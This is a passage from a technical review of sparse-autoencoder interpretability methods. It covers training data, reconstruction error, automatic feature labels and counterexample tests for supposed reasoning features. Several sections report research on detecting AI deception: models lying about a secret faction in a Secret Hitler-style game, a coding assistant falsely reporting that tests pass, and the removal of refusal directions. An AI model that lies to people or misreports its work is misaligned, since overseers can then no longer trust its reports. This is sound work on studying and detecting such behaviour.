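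Kissane and colleagues then removed each latent's write direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the SAE's training data or in the language model's, because the two datasets were so similar. Kissane and colleagues used the same language model for both SAEs, so the difference must come from the SAEs' training data. They also found that an SAE trained on chat data recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did, even when its activations came from the base model, which had not been through chat training.

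Rarity is a plausible explanation, but Kissane and colleagues offer it only as an intuition. They didn't count harmful requests in the Pile or check whether a larger SAE trained on it would find the direction. They also trained only one SAE on each dataset for the chat model, which is very small.

It is also unclear whether the chat latent represents refusing or the harmfulness of the request. An SAE trained only on users' instructions, without any replies, also did better than the Pile SAE in many of the tests. Testing the latent on harmful requests that the model answers would help separate the two interpretations, since a refusal latent should stay inactive on them.

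### Choosing the training text

Kissane and colleagues recommend training an SAE on text from the relevant domain when a general one fails. Another option is to add examples from that domain to a general dataset. They cite a claim by Bricken and colleagues that adding synthetic text related to bioweapons made an SAE learn more features for that subject.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) find suitable text by searching a large corpus for text similar to a few examples from a domain. They then continue training a general SAE on the results. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of papers into 13.9 million tokens of web text. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

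The specialised SAE had latents for more of the rare words in physics papers. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. This measure would miss concepts that aren't tied to a particular word.

They also tested whether specialised SAEs help to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. The classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it relied heavily on gender. They switched off gender-related latents and measured accuracy on male and female members of both professions. Accuracy in the lowest-scoring group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly eliminated the difference, with scores of 89.0% and 89.5%.

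This is useful evidence that specialised SAEs allow more precise edits, but gender is not a rare concept in web text. The researchers also used labelled examples from the balanced groups to choose which latents to switch off, and someone looking for an unknown concept would not have such examples.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest detecting deception as an application but do not test it. Given examples of a model deceiving someone, their search method would probably retrieve web text about deception rather than more such examples. Finding more would require transcripts in which a model deceives, and someone would first have to decide which transcripts qualify.

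### Giving rare examples more weight

Changing the loss can also help with concepts that do occur in the data but only rarely. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss with a tilted loss. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Each example then influences training in proportion to $e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}$. In a batch where 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, every example's weight approaches 1% as $t$ approaches zero, as in ordinary training. The poorly reconstructed example has a weight of 36% at $t = 1$ and 97% at $t = 2$.

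In a test on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, Muhamed and colleagues set $t$ to a billion, so that almost only the example with the highest loss in each batch affected training. The SAE reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error was slightly higher. On physics text, descriptions of latents predicted activations better for specialised SAEs with a tilted loss than for the other SAEs. But tilting also made latents fire more broadly, which the researchers say sacrifices some control over individual concepts.

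A tilted loss gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly, whatever the reason. These may include examples of rare concepts, but also unusual formatting or activations that no small set of latents could reconstruct. If enacted deception changes the activation only slightly, it will contribute little to the reconstruction error, and tilting will not help.

Chen and colleagues' method, Group Bias Adaptation, controls how often each latent fires. It divides latents into groups and gives each group a target frequency half that of the previous one, starting from a value such as 10%. If a latent fires more often than its target, the method makes it harder to activate by lowering its bias, the constant added before the activation function. If a latent almost never fires, the method raises its bias. Common and rare concepts can then each have latents that fire at a suitable rate.

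The method works well when the target frequencies suit the data. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 128 known features, counting a feature as recovered if a learned direction matched it closely enough. The method recovered all 128 features when the targets covered the full range of frequencies, but only five (3.9%) when the targets were badly chosen.

Nobody knows the right range for the abstract concepts in a real model. Chen and colleagues also treated any latent that fired on fewer than one in a million recent tokens as inactive and raised its bias. Those settings would work against a latent for a concept as rare as those near the threshold in the largest Sonnet SAE. On a real 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and learned more consistent features across random seeds. This is encouraging, but it doesn't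 show that the method found more of the rare concepts.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an SAE has no latent for a concept and no combination of other latents can represent it, the concept's contribution to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$, so the error is a natural place to look for missing abstract concepts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

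They found the best linear map $B$ for predicting the error from the activation, and used it to split the error into two parts:

$$h - \hat{h} = \underbrace{Bh}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(h - \hat{h} - Bh)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

A missing latent should contribute to the linear part of the error. For instance, the boasting coordinate that the SAE omitted in the Golden Gate example is a linear function of $h$. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict from the activation, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

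The researchers also estimated how the error changes with dictionary size. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, with about 60 active latents per token, they fitted the share of variance that an SAE with $W$ latents leaves unexplained as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the size. These fits give the following breakdown, in percentages of the activation's variance:

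| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear, disappears with size | Linear, remains | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that disappears to features that the SAE lacks and a larger one would learn. At a million latents, this part is only about 15% of the total error. The last row assumes that the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

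The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer unlearned features. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part still affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it is not simply irrelevant noise.

None of this shows which concepts are missing. They could be mostly concrete, such as the London boroughs without a latent in the Sonnet SAE. A concept spread thinly over hundreds of directions, as in Ma and colleagues' model of reasoning, would also leave a linear error. Such a concept might be part of the remaining 6.4%, but so might anything else too dense for a sparse code.

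A large reconstruction error on a deceptive passage would be weak evidence that the SAE lacks a deception feature, since the passage might just contain unusual vocabulary. A better test would be to train one probe on the errors and another on the reconstructions, using examples of enacted deception and honest examples with similar wording. If only the probe on the errors worked on new cases, the SAE would probably be discarding information about deception that the model had represented.

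## Automatic labels and the features they misname

An SAE can have a latent for an abstract concept without anyone finding it. Large dictionaries have too many latents to read, so analysts usually search labels written by a language model for a word such as "deception". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis about when the latent fires or how it affects the output. The usual ways of writing and checking these hypotheses work better for concrete features than for abstract ones, and a latent labelled "deception" may have little to do with a model deceiving anyone.

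### How a latent gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the models under study on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave another language model, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed. The explainer wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common.

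Another model, the scorer, tests the label by using it to predict the latent's activations on other excerpts. In simulation, the earliest of these tests, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the latent fires on them.

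These scores partly reflect the quality of a label. When people rated 81 labels against the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But the tests can disagree. A label that names the right words but misses the context they have to appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

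### Why concrete features are easier to label

If a latent's strongest excerpts all contain the words "Golden Gate", the explainer can label it from that repetition alone. Excerpts in which a speaker misleads someone may have no words in common, and the evidence that the speaker is misleading may lie outside the excerpt. For example, a 32-token excerpt around the coding assistant's false claim "All the tests pass" might not include the failure log, so an explainer could reasonably label a latent that fired there "reports of successful software tests". Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do poorly on features that are active over longer contexts, and left those for future work.

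The choice of excerpts also affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but predicted weaker activations poorly. Sampling from the whole range improved predictions of weaker activations but sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. An analyst who also scores a label only on strong activations won't notice that it predicts weaker ones poorly, just as the Arabic feature's strongest examples didn't show its weak activations on other text.

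A label can also be much broader than the latent and still score well. Suppose a latent fires only on reports of fraud trials, which make up 100 passages in a corpus of a million. The explainer labels it "deception", which fits those 100 passages and 4,900 others. A detection test might use the 100 activating passages and 100 random others. A scorer that applied the label perfectly would accept all the activating passages. It would wrongly accept an average of only about 0.5 of the random ones, because about one in 200 non-activating passages concerns deception. The label's accuracy would be above 99%, even though the latent fires on only 2% of the passages that fit the label.

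Automatic labels can misname concrete features too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" still scored highly for this feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into search patterns, so that a program could find all the text that fitted them. About half of the labels were practically perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

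Such a check works only for labels that a search pattern can express. Nobody can write a pattern that matches all deception, so the check can't cover labels for abstract concepts like this one, which need it most.

### One label for many latents

A label as broad as "deception" may fit dozens of latents in the same dictionary. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often features share a label in a public set of 722 features from two models, labeled by human experts. The set had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. On average, someone who knew a feature's label would be as uncertain about which feature it was as if they had to choose among seven equally likely ones.

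Some of this repetition is harmless, because the features come from many layers and a model may well represent plural nouns in several of them. The largest groups concern singular and plural words, so labels probably repeat more often in this set than in a whole dictionary. But ten features labelled "she" all came from a single layer and component, so differences between layers don't explain all the repetition. McCann expects more repetition among machine-written labels but did not measure it.

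Detection can't reveal the problem because it tests one latent at a time. If two latents fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a latent $f$ and a similar latent $g$, a judge compares a passage that activates only $f$ with one that activates only $g$, and picks the one that better fits $f$'s label. The score is the share of correct choices, averaged over several similar latents.

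If $f$ fires on fraud trials, $g$ fires on unfaithful lovers in novels, and both have the label "deception", the judge can only guess, so the score is about 0.5. Labelling $f$ "financial fraud" instead would give a score close to 1. McCann did not try the method on real machine-written labels, and estimates that it would need roughly 32 times as many judgements as detection. Another proposal, dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it, would need fewer judgements but is easy to defeat, because "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" would count as different labels.

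### Scores that change with the setup

If an analyst finds ten latents labelled "deception", choosing the one with the best score seems risky. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored about 250 latents from each of two models, changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the label. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the design of the SAE did.

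They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A reliability of 1 would mean that each latent always gets the same score, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. When they changed only the random draw of examples, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and that of simulation scores was about zero. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Average scores barely changed, so a paper that reports only averages would not show this.

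Low reliability partly reflects how similar the latents are, since small errors can reorder latents that are about equally easy to label. It is still a problem for someone who needs to pick one of them. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when only the wording of the label changed, which is surprising because they matched human ratings well in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. However, that comparison used only one setup, so the match doesn't show that fuzzing scores are stable across others.

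### Trained and randomised models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high scores at least show that an SAE has found something the language model learned. It compared SAEs for trained and untrained versions of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

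One untrained version was the model before training began. Two others had random numbers of similar size in place of the trained weights, one everywhere and the other everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that "dog" had no consistent representation.

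They trained TopK SAEs on all of these, then labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. The trained and randomised models got similar scores in many settings. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

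A randomised model can't have learned what deception is, but it still turns the same token into similar activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the token, and an explainer can label that latent. In a randomised model, one latent's strongest examples all contained the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Another latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company, but its label described individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". An analyst who saw only that label might think the model had a concept of authority.

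The scores were also insensitive to how well an SAE reconstructed the activations. For Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained a second SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than the standard SAE's, but its labels scored about as well.

This means that a good average score is weak evidence for abstract features, because latents for single words can produce it. SAEs may still find things in trained models that they don't find in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they have not ruled this out. Their result concerns average scores in one family of models.

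### Token entropy

To look for a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $i$ in its strongest examples, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits. If half of a latent's activation falls on "lie", a quarter on "fraud" and an eighth each on "bluff" and "forged", the entropy is $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75$ bits. Equal activation on 16 different tokens gives 4 bits.

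Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. One would expect this if the later layers of a trained model represent properties that many words can express, while a random network only passes on the identity of each token.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone does not measure abstractness. The control's latents had consistently high entropy, but they fired on unrelated tokens and their labels scored badly. High entropy together with a good label score is a better sign of abstractness, because the label then describes something that varied tokens have in common. Heap and colleagues found latents like this in the largest trained model, whereas in the randomised versions the scores tended to fall as entropy rose. But a latent for words that begin with S would also have high entropy and a good score,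 even though it detects spelling rather than an abstract concept.

Entropy can also be misleadingly low for an abstract feature. Kissane and colleagues' refusal latent fired mostly on formatting tokens. If its activation were split equally between two such tokens, its entropy would be only 1 bit, less than that of the latent for "lie" and "fraud". Yet the refusal latent was much closer to something the model does. Entropy measures how a latent's activation is spread across tokens, but an abstract feature may depend on what came before a token.

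### Labelled deception features while a model lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelled features track a model's own deception, using a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. They gave a model an invented record of play that ended in round six. The model was secretly the leader of the Fascist faction, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

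They then looked at Gemma 2 with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents fired reliably, and its label concerned secrecy in interactions. The game depends on secret roles, so that latent might fire on the game's text whether or not the model lies.

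The researchers also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B, using Goodfire's SAE and a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They found over a hundred latents with labels related to deception and set them to low or high values. The model, whose secret role was Slugmaster, kept claiming "I am a Snail". By contrast, when they turned down a latent with a label about bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

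The banana result shows that steering could work with this SAE, but it was an easier test, because a latent that promotes the word "banana" is enough to control whether the word appears. "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception, so turning down a latent for such words would not change the sentence.

DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They ran 2 to 30 trials per model, too few to meaningfully estimate how often each one lies. They also prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win, which raises Smith and colleagues' question about models that lie while playing a part.

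#### Three explanations for the silence

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong. An explainer given a few dramatic scenes might assign the label "deception and betrayal" to a latent that responds to emotional conflict. If so, the latent should also fail to activate on many ordinary texts about deception.

The labels could instead be correct for text that mentions deception but not apply to the model's own lies. "Misinformation in news contexts", another of the silent features, describes a kind of text, and a party game isn't news. But the full rules describe the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a latent for mentions of deception should fire there, even if it is silent when the model lies. Recording activations on the rules and on the lie separately would help distinguish this explanation from wrong labels.

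Finally, the SAE may have no single latent for this sort of lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that strategic deception may emerge from computations distributed too widely for individual features to capture. The SAE could also have failed to learn a direction that the model has, or split it among narrower latents. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and different ones could apply to different latents.

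#### The insider-trading comparison

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and grouped the responses by whether the model made the trade, identified it but didn't act, or refused. SAE activations for the trades and the refusals formed visibly separate clusters. The researchers took this as a sign that activations, considered together, can reveal whether a model complies with the rules.

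Contrastive selection identified the latents that differed most between the two groups, and the labels of the top four suggest a simpler explanation for the clusters. They concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that makes a trade would contain more of this material than a refusal even if the trade were legal. The responses were also grouped by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about trading. The clusters are therefore evidence that SAEs can distinguish trading from refusing, a concrete difference, but they provide little evidence about honesty.

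### Searching with a single word

If labels are unreliable, an analyst might instead enter a concept's name and see which latents fire. Informal tests on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, suggest that this can miss the latents that matter in a sentence. An independent researcher chose ten abstract terms, including "censorship" and "inequality", and ten concrete ones, including "limestone" and "volcano", then ran the model on each term alone and in five sentence openings, such as "Tell me about limestone".

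Abstract and concrete terms activated largely different latents, both when the terms stood alone and in the openings. Of the latents active on either group, about 15% were active on both when the terms stood alone, and about 17% on average in the openings. But the latents that separated the groups mostly differed between the two conditions. A latent's selectivity for abstract or concrete terms when they stood alone correlated at only 0.21 with its selectivity in a full prompt. Part of the reason may be that words such as "justice" have several meanings, and a sentence narrows down which one applies.

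Concrete terms also had more stable latents. Across the five openings, 57 latents favoured the concrete terms in at least four, and 18 favoured the abstract ones. The numbers for all five were 33 and 4. An analyst who tried a single phrasing would therefore be more likely to pick a latent that depends on that phrasing for an abstract concept than for a concrete one.

These figures are only suggestive because they come from ten terms on each side and one tiny model. Many of the abstract terms were political topics, so some of the latents probably responded to politics. Others responded to incidental properties of the chosen words, including one for the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain. The wording of the prompts also affected the separation, which was strongest when the abstract terms came after a phrase about a debate and the concrete ones after a phrase about components.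 Those phrases would themselves activate different latents.

### Labels based on what a latent promotes

A label can also describe a latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection. An explainer given only the input would have had to identify everything that leads a writer to mention reputation.

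*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of labeling latents by their effects on the model's output. The first takes the direction that a latent writes and computes which tokens it would promote if it went straight to the model's output. The second sets the latent to a high value while the model reads random text, and records which tokens' scores change most. An explainer then turns either list of tokens into a label.

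They compared these with labels based on activating text, using one test for inputs and one for outputs. For the input test, a language model used the label to write some sentences that should activate the latent and some that should not, and the researchers checked whether the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model separately with the latent and with two random ones, and a judge chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

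Labels based on activating text usually did better than output-based labels on the input test and worse on the output test. For SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Labels that combined all the evidence generally did best on both tests.

Combining the text that activates a feature with the words it promotes can also reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. One feature fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war, which together suggest "trade war" or "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents, the output-based label was more general for 23, the labels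 described complementary aspects for another 23, and they had no clear relation for 13. So a label based on activating text can be too narrow as well as too broad, and an analyst searching for a general concept might overlook a latent because its label names only one kind of example.

Output-based labels also helped to activate latents that had seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried up to 1,600 prompts on each latent that had no known activating text. They built the prompts from the tokens the latent promotes or wrote them to fit its labels. This activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream but only 9% of those from the model's feed-forward layers. Any activation counted as a success, and most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token. The result shows that these latents can fire, but it is weak evidence for what they represent.

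Output-based labels can only describe the words a latent promotes. That may be enough for concepts such as reputation or war, but a latent that made a model lie would promote "Snail" in one game, "Liberal" in another and "pass" in a false report about software tests. Those words might not stand out when the latent's effects are averaged over random text.

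## Testing a candidate feature with counterexamples

An analyst who distrusts labels can instead use contrastive selection, which means looking for latents that respond differently to texts with and without a concept. Researchers have used this and similar methods to find many candidate features for reasoning. A large difference shows that a latent responds to something in the reasoning texts, but that could be a word that usually comes with reasoning. Ma and colleagues tried to determine whether such latents detect reasoning or only words by writing texts on which a word detector should fail.

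### How a word can pass for reasoning

A text has many tokens, so the analyst first needs one number for each latent on each text. Ma and colleagues use the latent's highest activation on any token. They then compare reasoning texts with other texts using Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread within each set:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_R^2 + s_N^2}{2}}$$

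Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the latent's average activations on reasoning text and other text, and $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding standard deviations. This form of $s$ assumes that the two sets are the same size. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The analyst ranks all the latents by $d$ and keeps those at the top.

A latent for the word "wait" can rank very high. Suppose it activates at 10 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and that the word occurs in 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others. The averages are 4.0 and 0.2, the pooled standard deviation is 3.6, and $d$ is 1.05, a large effect.

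Now suppose another latent detects backtracking perfectly, however the writer phrases it. If 15% of the reasoning texts and none of the other texts contain backtracking, its $d$ is only 0.59. The ranking puts the word detector well above this perfect detector of one kind of reasoning, because the word occurs in more of the texts than backtracking does.

### The case for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026; first preprint March 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues make the most detailed case that such features exist. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, using a mixture of chatbot conversations and reasoning traces.

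They began with words. Comparing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with formal solutions to the same problems, they looked for words that were much more common in the reasoning, and removed those that are common in books anyway. From the rest they chose ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration, as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" do. They then scored each latent $i$ by

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

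where $\mu_i(R)$ is the latent's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and $\mu_i(N)$ is its average elsewhere. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the activation near those words is spread over the ten. A latent that fires near only one of them has an $H_i$ of 0 and can't get a positive score. One that fires equally near two of them keeps 43% of the left-hand term. The score therefore excludes a pure "wait" detector, which Cohen's $d$ does not, but it still favours latents tied to a small vocabulary.

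Galichin and colleagues manually inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores. They kept 46 that fired reliably in contexts of uncertainty, exploration or reflection across various kinds of task and that promoted words related to reasoning.

They then steered the model by adding a latent's write direction $w_i$ to each activation, scaled by the latent's maximum activation:

$$h' = h + \gamma\, a_i^{\max} w_i$$

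With $\gamma = 2$, nine of the 46 latents improved accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by at least half a percentage point. Another 29 changed it little, and eight reduced it by up to four points. The researchers tested the best nine, and one that shortened the model's reasoning, on two more benchmarks. They report consistent gains for seven of the ten. The largest was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where one latent raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers out of 30. Gains on MATH-500 were at most 2.2 points, and they are partly a result of choosing these latents for their accuracy on that benchmark.

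Steering the latent with the largest gain on AIME made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so the gain can't come from the model writing "wait" more often and thinking for longer. Some other latents did lengthen the reasoning, one of them by 14% to 21%.

#### Before and after reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues also asked when the features appear. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text, then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, reasoning text or both. They counted a feature as present if the direction of some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's. None of the 46 features were present at the start, and none appeared when only the model changed. Changing only the text made 4% appear, and changing both made 51% or 60% appear, depending on which was changed first.

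This is some evidence against the view that the 46 latents merely detect words. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on the same reasoning text should have learned latents for the same words. However, fine-tuning may have rotated the directions for those words, which would put latents for the same word below the 0.7 threshold. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss matches this way.

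#### What steering can show

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) similarly uses latents to control the model's reasoning. It looks for a latent associated with a particular reasoning strategy and adds that latent's direction while the model writes the next stretch of text. The steering must be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that the output becomes repetitive.

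Successful steering is weak evidence for what a latent represents, because editing activations along a direction can change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which one part of a direction correlates with a concept but doesn't affect the output, while another part affects the output but is normally dormant. Steering effects can also be fragile. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites tests on Llama 3.1 where the effects varied a good deal with the layer, strength and context.

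### Injecting a few tokens into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "let us consider". And it must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

They tested candidates in 22 configurations. Fourteen combine seven choices of model and layer with two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions (General Inquiry). Six more cover three older models, and two repeat one configuration with a different ranking method. The ordinary text came from the Pile, and all texts were 64 tokens long. In nearly every configuration, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences. The average $d$ of these latents ranged from 0.68 to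 1.04 across the main fourteen configurations. The invented "wait" latent would have been typical of these latents.

For each candidate, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text, and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting them along with the words that usually precede them. Then they computed $d$ between these texts and 500 ordinary texts without insertions, and classified the candidate by the largest effect from any of the eight methods.

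Across the main fourteen configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect, and 23% to 66% showed a large one. In the pooled lists, 44% of the candidates showed a large effect, 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% a negligible one, so the 45% to 90% range includes many latents that the tokens affected only slightly. Using the best of eight methods makes little difference to these figures, because chance would rarely produce even a $d$ of 0.2 with 500 texts on each side.

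Including the other eight configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. The older Gemma 2 models were the least sensitive to inserted tokens, with average effects between 0.2 and 0.3.

An average can also overstate how much of a latent's response the tokens explain. Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the mathematics text had the fewest triggered latents of the main fourteen configurations. There the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, while the medians were 26, 69 and 144. The insertions closed nearly the whole gap in the means but only about a third of the gap for a typical latent, probably because a few very active latents dominate the means.

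### Counterexamples written by a language model

Latents with a negligible effect might respond to something more abstract, so Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them in each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a latent's strongest tokens and examples, and asked it to propose what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, to try to activate the latent. It also paraphrased the latent's strongest reasoning examples, to try to keep it from activating.

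A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of error per round, and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then gave a verdict on the latent.

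The table gives the results for the main configurations. The middle four columns count the candidates by the effect of inserting tokens. The last two count the candidates that Gemini examined and those it confidently judged to be detecting something other than reasoning.

| Model, layer and reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible | Examined | Confidently rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
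| Gemma-3-12B, 17, maths | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 17, general | 47 | 11 | 25 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22, general | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 | 20 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27, maths | 38 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27, general | 29 | 16 | 19 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17, maths | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
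| Gemma-3-4B, 17, general | 46 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22, maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22, general | 47 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27, maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27, general | 39 | 15 | 18 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 | 20 | 19 |

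Gemini classified none of the 248 latents it evaluated in these configurations as genuine, and none of the 126 it evaluated in the other eight.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One latent fired on a first-person calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It did not fire on a paraphrase that kept the subtraction but dropped phrases like "I need to". But it fired strongly on a report about stocking a break room with coffee, written with many adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly".

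#### The steering study

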